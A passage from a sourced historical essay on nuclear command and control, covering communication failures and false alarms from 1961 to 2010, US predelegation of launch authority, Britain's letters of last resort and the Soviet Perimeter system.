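All the routes ran through a single relay station in Colorado, but the accounts disagree about what went wrong there. Chiles attributes the failure to a telephone technician's error, the Pugwash account to an overheated motor, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* to an AT&T switch. In some versions, the command also lost contact with all three of its missile-warning sites, but the third, in Yorkshire, had not yet opened. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, lists Thule and Clear, Alaska, as the first two. The Pugwash page adds a reader's recollection that the order reached one base as an "Alpha" alert, which he remembered as an order to fly straight to the targets. This detail is doubtful, because in the command's exercises Alpha was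 the mildest of four grades and only sent crews running to their aircraft. The accounts agree on the single relay station and the radio check.

This was a common-cause failure, and another invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose a headquarters has three lines and each fails harmlessly with probability 0.01 in a given hour. If the lines are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With the tense-week prior of 0.001, the chance of an attack given three dead lines is then 99.9%. If all three lines instead pass through one relay station, which fails with probability 0.001, they go dead together about a thousand times as often, and the chance of an attack is back to about 47%.

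Counting dead links overstates the evidence of an attack when the links share a component. A second dead line adds information only if a harmless failure of the first could have left it working. If both lines depend on the same relay, power supply or software, one fault can cut both. Headquarters may not know that the lines share a component. The staff in Omaha had paid for redundant lines, but the telephone company had routed them through one building.

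### The solar storm of May 1967

Putting systems in separate buildings doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently either. By 1967 the three warning radars stood in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire, but all worked at 440 megahertz. Late on 23 May, they began to suffer heavy interference. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, traces it to a burst of radio noise from the sun that was the strongest recorded until then at some frequencies. The sun was low in the sky and visible from all three stations. Nobody was measuring the sun's radio noise at 440 megahertz, but readings at nearby frequencies leave little doubt about the cause.

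Officers took the interference for jamming, and Cold War commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning sensors as a potential act of war. The inference was reasonable given what planners had assumed. Wainstein and colleagues write that an enemy could blind these radars, but that the United States could treat the blinding as a possible sign of attack, so the enemy would lose the advantage of surprise. This works as a deterrent to jamming, but blinding is a reliable sign of attack only if planners have accounted for the other things that can blind a radar, and they had not accounted for a solar burst of this size.

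The Air Force happened to have its own solar forecasters. It had started the forecasting service in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and had since moved it into NORAD's command complex. On 23 May 1967 the forecasters used observations of the flare to persuade senior officers that the sun had probably caused the interference. National Geographic reports that staff identified the natural cause after about ten minutes. The forecasters' evidence came from solar observatories, so it did not depend on the radars. It also favoured the solar explanation, because a great flare would account for interference at three distant radars facing the sun, while there was no reason to expect Soviet jamming to coincide with a flare.

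Knipp and colleagues believe that bombers were in position to take off but did not. They rely partly on the memories of participants, some of whom are co-authors, and on tributes to a forecasting officer who died in 2015. An official account from 1995 mentions a "near incident" without describing it. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, no detailed record exists of what each air base did. The solar burst is well documented, but there is less evidence about how close war came.

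The same storm that resembled an enemy attack was also disrupting the radio that commanders would have needed to recall bombers in the air. Knipp and colleagues add that crews were trained to complete the mission unless clearly recalled. This seems to conflict with the "fail safe" scheme of 1958, under which bombers that received no instruction would turn back.

Solar forecasters now routinely warn the military of solar bursts. In July 2002, after a burst much less famous than the one in 1967, a radar site reported "multiple inbounds" (incoming targets), but there were none.

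### Submarine B-59

In the 1961 and 1967 cases, headquarters staff had lost a warning source but could still talk to one another and to their forces. The officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 were much more isolated. On 27 October 1962, American ships found B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. While it stayed deep to escape, it could not receive radio, so its officers could not learn from Moscow whether war had begun. Washington had sent Moscow notice that such charges were a signal to surface, but Soviet submariners later said that it never reached them.

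The accounts of two men on board differ from the popular version, summarized in Arms Control Wonk (2010), in which three officers voted on whether to fire the torpedo and Vasily Arkhipov vetoed it. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on the submarine, remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, saying that war might already have started above them and ordering the crew to ready the torpedo. Orlov said Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. Arkhipov, speaking in 1997, said the danger came later, when American aircraft flew low over the surfaced submarine and fired their guns. A captain could have taken this for an attack and dived to fight. Some other Soviet submarine officers have doubted that anyone came close to firing.

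The lesson about lost contact depends on which account is right. If Orlov is right, Savitsky briefly concluded from lost contact and nearby explosions that there was a war. But both happened because the Americans were hunting the submarine, which stayed deep to avoid them and so lost radio contact, while they dropped charges. They would have done the same in a blockade without a war. The charges' failure to sink the submarine, as charges dropped in earnest might have done, was stronger evidence about whether a war had begun. If Arkhipov is right, loss of contact mattered less than the gunfire, although a captain who had heard from Moscow that morning might have read the gunfire differently.

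B-59's crew could check whether war had begun by surfacing, but this was dangerous because a submarine that surfaces among enemy destroyers gives up its main protection. B-59 did surface, and its officers found ships and aircraft that were harassing them but not trying to destroy them. The accounts agree on these events, even though what Arkhipov said below deck is uncertain.

### Fifty missiles at F.E. Warren

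Just before two in the morning on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with 50 Minuteman missiles. The crews still had contact with their commanders, so this was not the kind of communication loss that matters for delegated authority. It is still the best-documented case of officers trying to work out why a nuclear system had stopped communicating.

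VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* describes transcripts in which a lieutenant told a support centre that he had no idea what was happening. Crews saw error messages and warnings of "launch facility down". An officer woke a colonel to say that nothing had launched and nobody was dead. At first the staff could not rule out a rogue crew, someone tapping the buried cables or a hacker.

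The Air Force gave a more mundane explanation. The five launch control centres take turns sending electronic queries to the missiles, and one of them "didn't wait to take its turn", a spokesman said in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the result was like 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency, and denied that there had been an outright outage. VICE News traced the fault to a circuit card that a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours earlier and that had come loose by a sixteenth of an inch. This was a clear common-cause failure, since one badly seated card made 50 missiles seem to disappear.

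The crews had several ways to check the fault. They switched all 50 missiles to a single control centre and took the other centres off the network until the traffic cleared, which took about 45 minutes. Security teams with cameras spent several hours visiting every silo. Similar faults had occurred twice in 1998, so technicians had a known harmless explanation to test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010), officials became less concerned once they saw that the problem was technical. The outage also happened during a calm period, and the leadership was plainly alive, since officials briefed President Obama on the incident.

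Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in TIME's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the crews had lost their ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch. Without a cancellation, the missiles would have fired after about half an hour, before the teams could have reached every silo. He called this a remote worst case, and it also required the intruder to have the unlocking codes. The Air Force said there had never been any danger of an unauthorised launch.

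Obama ordered an inquiry into whether a hacker could have done such a thing. It finished in December 2011 and remained secret. Blair later wrote that it had found the missiles vulnerable to a disabling cyber-attack, but the retired colonel Robert Morris, who co-wrote it, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Specialists had a year to investigate and still left a dispute about what a hacker could do, so a crew with half an hour would have little chance of ruling out a cyber-attack as a cause.

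### What independent evidence would look like

In 1961 and 1967, officers had access to a source that did not depend on the part that had failed. The bomber near Thule did not use the Colorado relay, and the solar observatories did not use the radars. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) recounts a similar end to the training-tape false alarm of November 1979, which officers dismissed after six minutes when satellite data failed to confirm an attack.

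When an officer's communication links have failed, good evidence of a nuclear attack should not depend on the route, power supply, software or physical principle that has already failed. It should look different after a nuclear attack than after a fault or a cyber-attack. It must also reach the officer, which rules out most of what a headquarters can use if the officer is on a submarine.

Detecting nuclear explosions directly comes close to showing whether an attack caused a loss of contact. After the 1961 scare, the United States completed the Bomb Alarm System, a network of optical sensors that reported nuclear flashes. According to NORAD's history for late 1962, the system began operating on 1 September that year, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the Thule and Clear radar stations. If Thule had had such a sensor during the scare, staff in Omaha might have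 learned whether it had been attacked without relying on a passing bomber.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 47%, and that detectors miss one real attack in 20 and give a false alarm one time in 100 when there is no attack. If a working detector reports no explosion, the chance of an attack falls to about 4%. If it reports an explosion, the chance rises to about 99%. But if the detector's signal travels through the same dead relay, the officer receives nothing from it and the chance stays at 47%. A detector that regularly sends "no explosion" is therefore far more useful than one that transmits only when it detects a flash, because its operator can distinguish the absence of an explosion from a broken link.

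The Bomb Alarm System had its own false alarms. According to Chiles, it signalled nuclear explosions in Arizona and South Carolina during the 1965 power cut in the north-eastern United States. Wentworth passes on a second-hand recollection that when a B-52 crashed near Thule in 1968, it struck the alarm's cable and set off a false report of a detonation. The base had shut down its outgoing communications at the same time. If the story is accurate, a single crash produced two apparently independent signs of attack, because staff in Omaha saw both a detonation signal and a silent base.

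Hayes, summarising Ashton Carter's work from 1987, reports that conflicting readings are normal in a warning system because its sensors measure different things and are not closely calibrated against each other. Adding many more sensors can increase the number of conflicts and create new shared faults in the computers that combine the data. A source that is likely to be right when the others are wrong is more useful, even if it is crude.

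A submarine crew that loses contact with its command might check civilian radio stations for independent evidence of whether its country has been attacked. A nuclear attack would probably silence most of the country's broadcasters, while a fault in a naval transmitter would not affect them. British submarine captains reportedly make checks of this kind before opening their sealed orders. A genuine, current news bulletin would be strong evidence that the country had not been destroyed, but silence would be weaker evidence that it had, because the antenna might be broken or the submarine too far away. An AI assessment would also need evidence that can distinguish an attack from a fault, since software that reads only the failed links adds no new evidence.

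## Launch authority granted in advance to commanders

Under ordinary rules, only the leader can order a nuclear launch, so a commander who is fairly sure that a nuclear attack has cut off contact may still have no right to fire. Some governments have authorized commanders in advance to launch in this situation. The United States did so secretly in the 1950s, and its declassified documents, though heavily censored, are probably the best public evidence of how a state has tried to write down the conditions for such a launch.

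### Succession, delegation and physical ability

People use the word "delegation" for several different arrangements. In a hypothetical case, a nuclear explosion destroys the capital and kills the president. A general in an airborne command post has confirmed the explosion and has the codes that unlock the missiles, but can't reach any civilian leader. Whether the general may order retaliation depends on which arrangement is in place.

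| Arrangement | What happened before noon | May the general order retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The law named the next president, who is alive but out of reach | No. The new president has the authority, even if nobody can find them |
| Predelegation | Last year, the president signed a permission to retaliate after a nuclear attack if contact fails | Yes, if both conditions hold, and only until contact returns |
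| Delegation during a crisis | At eleven o'clock, the president telephoned the general and gave permission to use nuclear weapons | Yes, within the limits the president set, even if the lines still work |
| Sealed instructions | The president left an envelope to open if the government is destroyed | It depends on what the president wrote |
| Physical ability alone | The president gave no permission, but the codes are on board | No, although no lock would prevent it |

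Presidential succession transfers the whole office, so the authority to order a launch stays with one civilian. *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons*, an online archive entry from President and the Bomb, summarises a report that found this authority does not pass to the military chain of command. If an attack killed or disabled the president and all seventeen successors, nobody knows who could lawfully order retaliation.

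American officials have confused succession with delegation. In March 1964, Lyndon Johnson discussed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff what commanders should do if they couldn't reach him. According to an aide's notes, power would pass to the vice president and then to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that there was no vice president at the time and that the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. McNamara could therefore have held the power only by delegation.

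A sealed order to retaliate leaves less to the subordinate than predelegation does. The leader has already chosen to retaliate, and the recipient judges only whether it is time to open the envelope. Under predelegation, the commander also decides whether to retaliate, so an envelope containing the words "use your own judgement" is a form of predelegation. A person still gives the order in all these cases, but some states have sought to reduce that person's role, as with the Soviet Perimeter system and North Korea's law on retaliation.

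### From Truman to Johnson

Harry Truman wanted no subordinate to decide when to drop an atomic bomb. In 1948 he told his defence secretary that he did not intend to leave that decision to "some dashing lieutenant colonel", as Knight-Boyle recounts. He left the bombs in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who had a bomb could detonate it.

General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, did not have custody of the atomic bombs his aircraft would carry. LeMay later said that in 1950 he reached an understanding with General Robert Montague, who commanded Sandia Base in New Mexico, the centre of the military's atomic weapons organisation. Montague would hand over the weapons if an attack destroyed Washington and no orders came. No known document shows that Truman approved this. The arrangement would have given LeMay the ability to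 use nuclear weapons but not the authority.

Dwight Eisenhower was the first president known to have given commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In February 1956, he asked the National Security Council to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and suggested that he would use every weapon at hand. That April, Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, by the council's executive secretary, James Lay, lists the area covered as the United States, its territories and the coastal air-defence zones, with a further item censored. The military put the permission into effect in December 1956.

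On 22 May 1957, Eisenhower approved the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" ("expenditure" is the military term for use). It extended advance authority to defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. These additions could not take effect until the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and the president approved them.

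That took more than two years. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Eisenhower approved the instructions to individual commanders in late 1959. He continued revising the general text until May 1960. The Archive, a research institute in Washington, won the release of many of these papers.

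Eisenhower's successors kept the arrangement. Eisenhower and an aide showed John F. Kennedy the book of advance authorisations on 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy took office, according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020). Kennedy left the authorisations in place through the Berlin and Cuban crises. Johnson approved an updated version on 26 March 1964, on the understanding that it was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

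The public knew about the air-defence permission, but the broader instructions stayed secret until the early 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975) recounts that General Earl Partridge of NORAD told the New York Times in October 1958 that his command could fire a nuclear weapon without the president's specific approval. The newspaper recalled the interview during the 1964 election campaign and reported no sign that anyone had withdrawn the permission. In the same campaign, Senator Barry Goldwater proposed letting local commanders use small nuclear weapons, and Johnson replied that no president could "divest himself of the responsibility for such a decision". Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that Eisenhower might accuse him of deception and advised him to make a statement, but Johnson did not correct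 the record.

### The trigger conditions

The clearest overview of the instructions is the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), which Bundy wrote for Johnson the day after that warning. It covers four situations.

| Situation | Effort to reach the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Against military targets in the air or at sea |
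| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, on the same condition | Against military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States (retaliation) | Every effort | A strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | Against the hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

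In the first two cases, a commander could fire without calling the president if there was no time, even if his telephone worked. Only the last two cases required him to try to reach the president. The National Security Archive's commentary on the memorandum applies the phrase about preserving the command to both of the last two cases, but Bundy applied it only to attacks on forces abroad. Under Bundy's wording, an officer about to lose a fleet could stop calling earlier than one about to order an attack on the Soviet Union.

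Advance launch authority went to "Authorizing Commanders", including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. After a nuclear attack on the United States, the defence secretary could also order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Lay writes that the 1957 authorisation could extend no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. By December 1958, Eisenhower wanted even an officer of that rank, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, to need his specific approval.

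It is less certain that commanders kept to this limit. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied Pacific command arrangements as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalled that Admiral Harry Felt in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days. Felt had passed the authority down to officers who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. If Ellsberg was right, one of the conditions for nuclear use was routinely met in peacetime, which made confirming an attack more important. His account is a participant's memory, and none of the released instructions confirms it.

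The draft that Lay reviewed in 1958 defined an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or its major forces. Minor incidents did not count. Attacks on forces abroad had to show an "evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". A conventional assault could meet this test. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) gives the example of Warsaw Pact troops overwhelming American forces in West Germany, after which the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

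The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", as authenticated by procedures that the president had approved, before the commander could retaliate. It separately required that the commander could not communicate with the Joint Chiefs. On this reading, losing contact was necessary for retaliation but did not prove that an attack had occurred.

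The Atlantic commander's version seems to let him treat a loss of communications as proof of an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required him to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use each one. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. The preceding pages, which are missing, may have required other evidence too.

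If the instructions let a commander use his delegated authority once every communication route was silent, they relied on those routes being independent. The instructions were already in force in November 1961, when the failure of a single relay station cut Strategic Air Command's supposedly separate warning lines. A commander who tried every line could still be misled by the silence if nobody knew that the lines shared a point of failure.

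Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, dates an early draft to February 1957. The draft allowed commanders to use only the size and number of weapons, and strike only the military targets, that were "necessary", and required them to report any use to the president immediately. The 1959 instructions allowed retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible", and launches from allied territory were subject to agreements with the host country.

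The permission lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or another person "empowered to act in his stead". The Atlantic commander also had to warn the crews of his manned retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Restored contact could therefore stop a bomber attack already under way, but not missiles that had been launched.

Several essential parts of the three memoranda are still secret. In the Atlantic commander's version, the rest of the sentence after "You may expend nuclear weapons" is blank. The censors removed pages 3 to 6 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, along with the limits on retaliation in all three commanders' versions and most of the procedure for confirming an attack. The memoranda may also be drafts that later texts replaced. The general instructions, released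 in 2001, fill some gaps but are also partly censored. Burr reports that the Defense Department's representative apparently objected to full release because some passages related to war plans still in effect.

### Objections inside the government

At a meeting in June 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that the instructions would leak, and that allied governments would then restrict American use of nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces. The State Department also thought the president's control of the weapons was a great political advantage. In response, Eisenhower limited the instructions to six or seven commanders, each of whom would certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

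Officials also made defence of forces abroad subject to "applicable agreements or understandings, if any" with the country concerned. In one clause, this wording replaced a requirement to obtain the country's consent. Lay thought the change was significant because consent would now be needed only if an agreement called for it. The text addressed Dulles's fear of losing freedom of action better than the allies' interest in being asked. Eisenhower also told the State Department to review existing agreements and seek changes to any that prevented American forces from defending themselves.

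On 30 January 1961, Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach the president might answer a large Soviet attack by starting a thermonuclear war "on his own initiative". The instructions were meant to prevent this by excluding minor attacks and, by 1964 at the latest, by forbidding strikes on the Soviet Union in response to an attack on forces abroad. The 1958 draft had allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons against all elements of the attacking forces, including those on Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay noted that, with long-range weapons, such a defence might become equivalent to retaliation. Bundy's later summary suggests that this weakness was corrected, but the text of the correction isn't public.

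The 1964 ban also depended on Soviet leaders recognising that any American nuclear weapons exploding among their troops in Germany were a limited response, and accepting that limit. The National Security Archive points out that Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

Eisenhower worried about mistakes. He said giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. He had the wording tightened so that no commander would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In November 1959 he asked the deputy defence secretary to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

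In January 1963, McNamara told colleagues that a commander might confuse an accidental launch or explosion with an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. The requirement to confirm that an attack had "in fact occurred" did not fully address this concern, since a single accidental explosion could satisfy it. McNamara nevertheless recommended the updated instructions to Johnson fourteen months later, and the available documents don't explain why.

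### The revision of October 1968

By 1968 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. On 14 October, McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, told Johnson that the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. Clifford proposed letting commanders limit the scale of the response and direct it at one country alone, because the attack might be small or accidental. Under his proposal, the response to a conventional attack would also be conventional.

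The 1968 revision narrowed what a commander could do. Tom Johnson, a White House aide, recorded the discussion in the *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968). Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy, called the change essential and added, "This was dangerous." The service chiefs agreed, and the president approved the change the next day. The commanders with the largest nuclear responsibilities also received rules for passing on their "personal authority" if they became unavailable.

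Clifford's description is hard to reconcile with the earlier papers. The 1959 texts permitted retaliation against the enemy responsible, and Bundy's 1964 summary mentioned only the Soviet Union. Burr suggests that the war plans may explain the difference. The first joint plan, from 1960, targeted the whole Soviet bloc, including China. Later plans let a president spare a country, but the Furtherance instructions apparently did not tell commanders to do so. A commander authorized to retaliate might have had no smaller plan he was allowed to choose.

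Burr calls the old response "automatic", and Knight-Boyle dates it from 1957 to 1968. Both claims go somewhat beyond the evidence. The notes are an aide's record of a brief oral summary and give no starting date, and a commander would still have had to confirm the attack and issue the order. But the notes show that the people responsible for the instructions believed these could have led to an attack on a country that had done nothing.

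### American predelegation since 1968

Knight-Boyle writes that the United States narrowed these permissions over the following decades and eventually abolished them. The last formal permission appears to have belonged to the head of NORAD, who until 1992 could use low-yield weapons to defend American or Canadian territory. He could do so only under severe restrictions and after repeatedly trying to reach civilian leaders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also weakened the original case for delegation.

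Other accounts are less definite. Bruce Blair, whose research traced predelegation at least into the late 1980s, dated the rollback to about 1993 and wrote that the military kept the codes it had already received. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* (1998), citing unnamed sources, that some elements survived. The White House declined to comment. In 2016 a State Department advisory board ruled out predelegation in a general paper on strategic stability, but allowed that arrangements for when nobody can reach the political leadership, the case that matters most to an isolated commander, "might be an exception".

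Official statements that only the president can authorise nuclear use don't settle whether commanders have been given launch authority in advance. The Defense Department told Congress this in August 1975, when, according to Blair's evidence, predelegation was still in force. The statement could still have been true, because a commander acting under predelegation would be using authority that came from the president. Similar wording in the 2024 report on nuclear strategy is therefore weak evidence that there is no predelegation now.

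A more recent document is also inconclusive. In December 2017, Strategic Command's chief lawyer answered by email a question from Vice Admiral Charles Richard about "delegation of nuclear release authority". Hayes (2026) published the email in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* after a freedom of information request. The readable parts concern presidential succession and how to authenticate the person exercising the president's powers. Censors removed most of the legal analysis, so the email shows only that a senior officer was still asking about delegation in 2017.

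Since submarine and missile crews now need a code from outside, any surviving arrangement would have to involve a headquarters that has the codes.

### Whether a president may delegate the power

The 1975 Congressional Research Service paper also examines the law and concludes that the president may delegate launch authority to subordinate officers "virtually without limitation". Its argument starts from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Presidents have always let officers choose tactics and weapons in war, and the analyst, Andrew Mayer, found no constitutional or statutory exception for nuclear weapons.

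A general statute on delegation lets the president assign functions to Senate-confirmed officials, provided that the assignment is in writing and published in the Federal Register, the government's public journal. A secret launch permission doesn't meet the publication requirement. Mayer argued that a president's military powers come from a separate source, and that Congress probably can't impose such a condition on them. He also found nothing forbidding delegation in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the president transfer weapons to the military for whatever use "he deems necessary".

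Mayer makes a strong case that delegation is lawful unless Congress forbids it. His case is weaker on whether Congress could forbid it, because he assumed the "absence of a specific congressional restriction". The lawsuits he found concerned nuclear testing and did not help. He also worked from published sources and did not know whether any delegation existed.

Johnson said while campaigning that no president could divest himself of responsibility. A president who authorises a general to retaliate is still answerable for having done so, even if the general makes the decision. The permission can also outlast the president who gave it, as Eisenhower's did when Kennedy left it in force, so an isolated commander could be acting on the judgement of someone who left office years before.

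### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain gives its missile submarine captains sealed instructions. A launch must be authorised by the prime minister or a deputy the prime minister has chosen in advance, and at least one of the country's four missile submarines is always on patrol. Each new prime minister also writes a letter by hand to the captains, for use if an attack has destroyed the government and killed the deputies. The letters stay in safes on board until the prime minister leaves office, when officials destroy them unread. Most of what the public knows about them therefore comes from interviews by the historian Peter Hennessy and other researchers.

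According to these accounts, a letter may tell the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to place the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia, if that ally still exists. People have described these options to the prime minister, but nobody outside government can check what any prime minister wrote. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, told Hennessy that he would have ordered retaliation if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, who had been a deputy for this decision in the 1960s, later said he would not have retaliated.

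The captain must first decide that the British state has fallen. The procedure is secret, but Hennessy reports that it involves a series of checks after naval broadcasts stop, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The checks reportedly take days. A hidden submarine can wait that long, and the delay gives engineers time to restore the broadcasts if a harmless fault stopped them.

The captain's discretion depends on the instructions in the letter. "Use your own judgement" leaves the captain to decide whether to kill a very large number of people on behalf of a state that may no longer exist. Under an order to retaliate, the captain would still need to identify the attacker, perhaps from news received before communications were lost, because a prime minister writing two years earlier couldn't have known who would attack. An order to join an ally would reduce the captain's discretion,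 but only if the submarine could contact that ally.

By most public accounts, British submarines have no lock that requires a code from ashore, so the crew can physically fire without one, and the letter supplies the authority. The captain still needs other officers to carry out the launch. Britain's system therefore depends much less on communications than the American one, but relies more heavily on the crew's discipline.

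### Pakistan's short-range weapons

Commentators often claim that Pakistan has given, or would give, field commanders the authority to use its short-range nuclear weapons. Their concern stems from the Nasr missile, which Pakistan first tested in 2011. Its range is roughly 60 to 70 kilometres, so it would have to be fairly near the front to strike an invading Indian army, and Indian forces could overrun it there or cut its communications.

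Analysts infer from this that Pakistan would have to delegate authority during a war or risk losing the weapons before using them. The inference is reasonable and consistent with Narang's argument that every nuclear state gives up some control at some point. But the inference is based on incentives, and Pakistan could instead accept the loss of some missiles or send the codes only at the last moment.

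Pakistani officials say that the National Command Authority, a body of senior civilian and military leaders, keeps central control over all the country's nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones. They have an obvious reason to say this, since foreign governments worry about the weapons' security. Nobody has published a Pakistani order comparable to Eisenhower's instructions or documented a field commander receiving launch authority in advance. Delegation in a crisis is a real possibility, but the public evidence does not support the claim that Pakistani field commanders already have this authority in peacetime.

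## Retaliation arranged to follow the loss of the leadership

Predelegation still depends on a subordinate who has survived, understands what has happened and is willing to fire. A government that doubts any of this can try to ensure retaliation after the loss of its leadership through automatic release, in which a launch order goes out once trigger conditions hold, with no new decision by a person. Journalists have attributed automatic release to both the Soviet Union and North Korea, in each case on mixed evidence.

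### Automatic release and predelegation

In a hypothetical bunker, one lamp lights when sensors detect a nuclear explosion, and another lights when the line to the capital goes dead. If a circuit sends the launch order whenever both lamps are lit, release is automatic. If an officer may then choose whether to retaliate, the officer has predelegated authority. An officer with strict orders to press a launch button whenever both lamps are lit is harder to classify. This is also automatic release because, although the officer sends the order, the leader made the whole decision in advance.

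Unlike a circuit, the officer with strict orders can still disobey by refusing to press the button if he suspects a fault. The number of people between the trigger and the launch therefore matters, as well as what the rules allow them to do. A British submarine captain with a letter ordering retaliation is in a similar position to this officer, except that he must first satisfy himself that the British state has fallen.

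### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union began developing Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, in 1974. An earlier system, Signal, let headquarters send any of 30 prepared orders to the missile units, but someone at headquarters had to be alive to send one. Perimeter, which entered service in January 1985, was meant to work even if nobody there survived.

Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had helped to develop the system, described its logic to *Wired* magazine for a 2009 article. Combined with what other specialists have said about the bunker and the rockets, his account gives this sequence:

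1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. A network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitors the country for nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion on Soviet soil, the system checks whether any link to the war room of the General Staff, the military high command, still works.
4. If a link works, and 15 minutes to an hour pass with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down. The designers reasoned that officials who could order retaliation must still be alive.
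5. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the duty crew in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
6. If the crew decides to retaliate, it launches command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

The command rocket is a converted ballistic missile that carries a radio transmitter instead of a nuclear warhead. Engineers flew seven between 1979 and 1986. Six flights succeeded and one partly succeeded. Bruce Blair told the *New York Times* in 1993 that the bunkers would signal to the rockets at low frequency through underground antennas. He said the rockets' broadcast would also reach bombers and, through radio relays, submarines.

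These conditions are much stricter than a loss of communications alone. The failed relay station that alarmed Strategic Air Command in November 1961 would not have met them, because no sensor had detected an explosion. The sensors also respond to different physical effects. For example, an earthquake shakes the ground but does not raise the level of radiation.

The sensors cannot identify who caused an explosion or whether it was deliberate. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident during a crisis, and a separate fault had cut the General Staff's lines, both conditions would have been met without any attack. A Soviet crew in 1985 might also have assumed that the attacker was the United States or one of its allies. That assumption is less safe now that more countries have nuclear weapons.

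Yarynich saw Perimeter partly as a safeguard against hasty decisions. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, instead of launching under attack, because retaliation would follow even if the warning proved right and the leader died. This benefit depends on the leader trusting the system, since a leader who doubts that the bunker or the rockets would survive has as much reason to launch early as he would without it.

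### Whether a person decides

In the early 1990s several former Soviet officials discussed the system with BDM, an American defence contractor. Their accounts conflict.

| Official | Account of the system |
|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | It existed. Once activated in a crisis, it would launch all missiles automatically when sensors detected an attack, even if every command centre was gone |
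| Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff official for doctrine | Planners considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous, and better warning later made it unnecessary |
| Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser on strategic arms | It was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s, but not completely automatic, because someone had to activate it |
| Viktor Surikov, former deputy director of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

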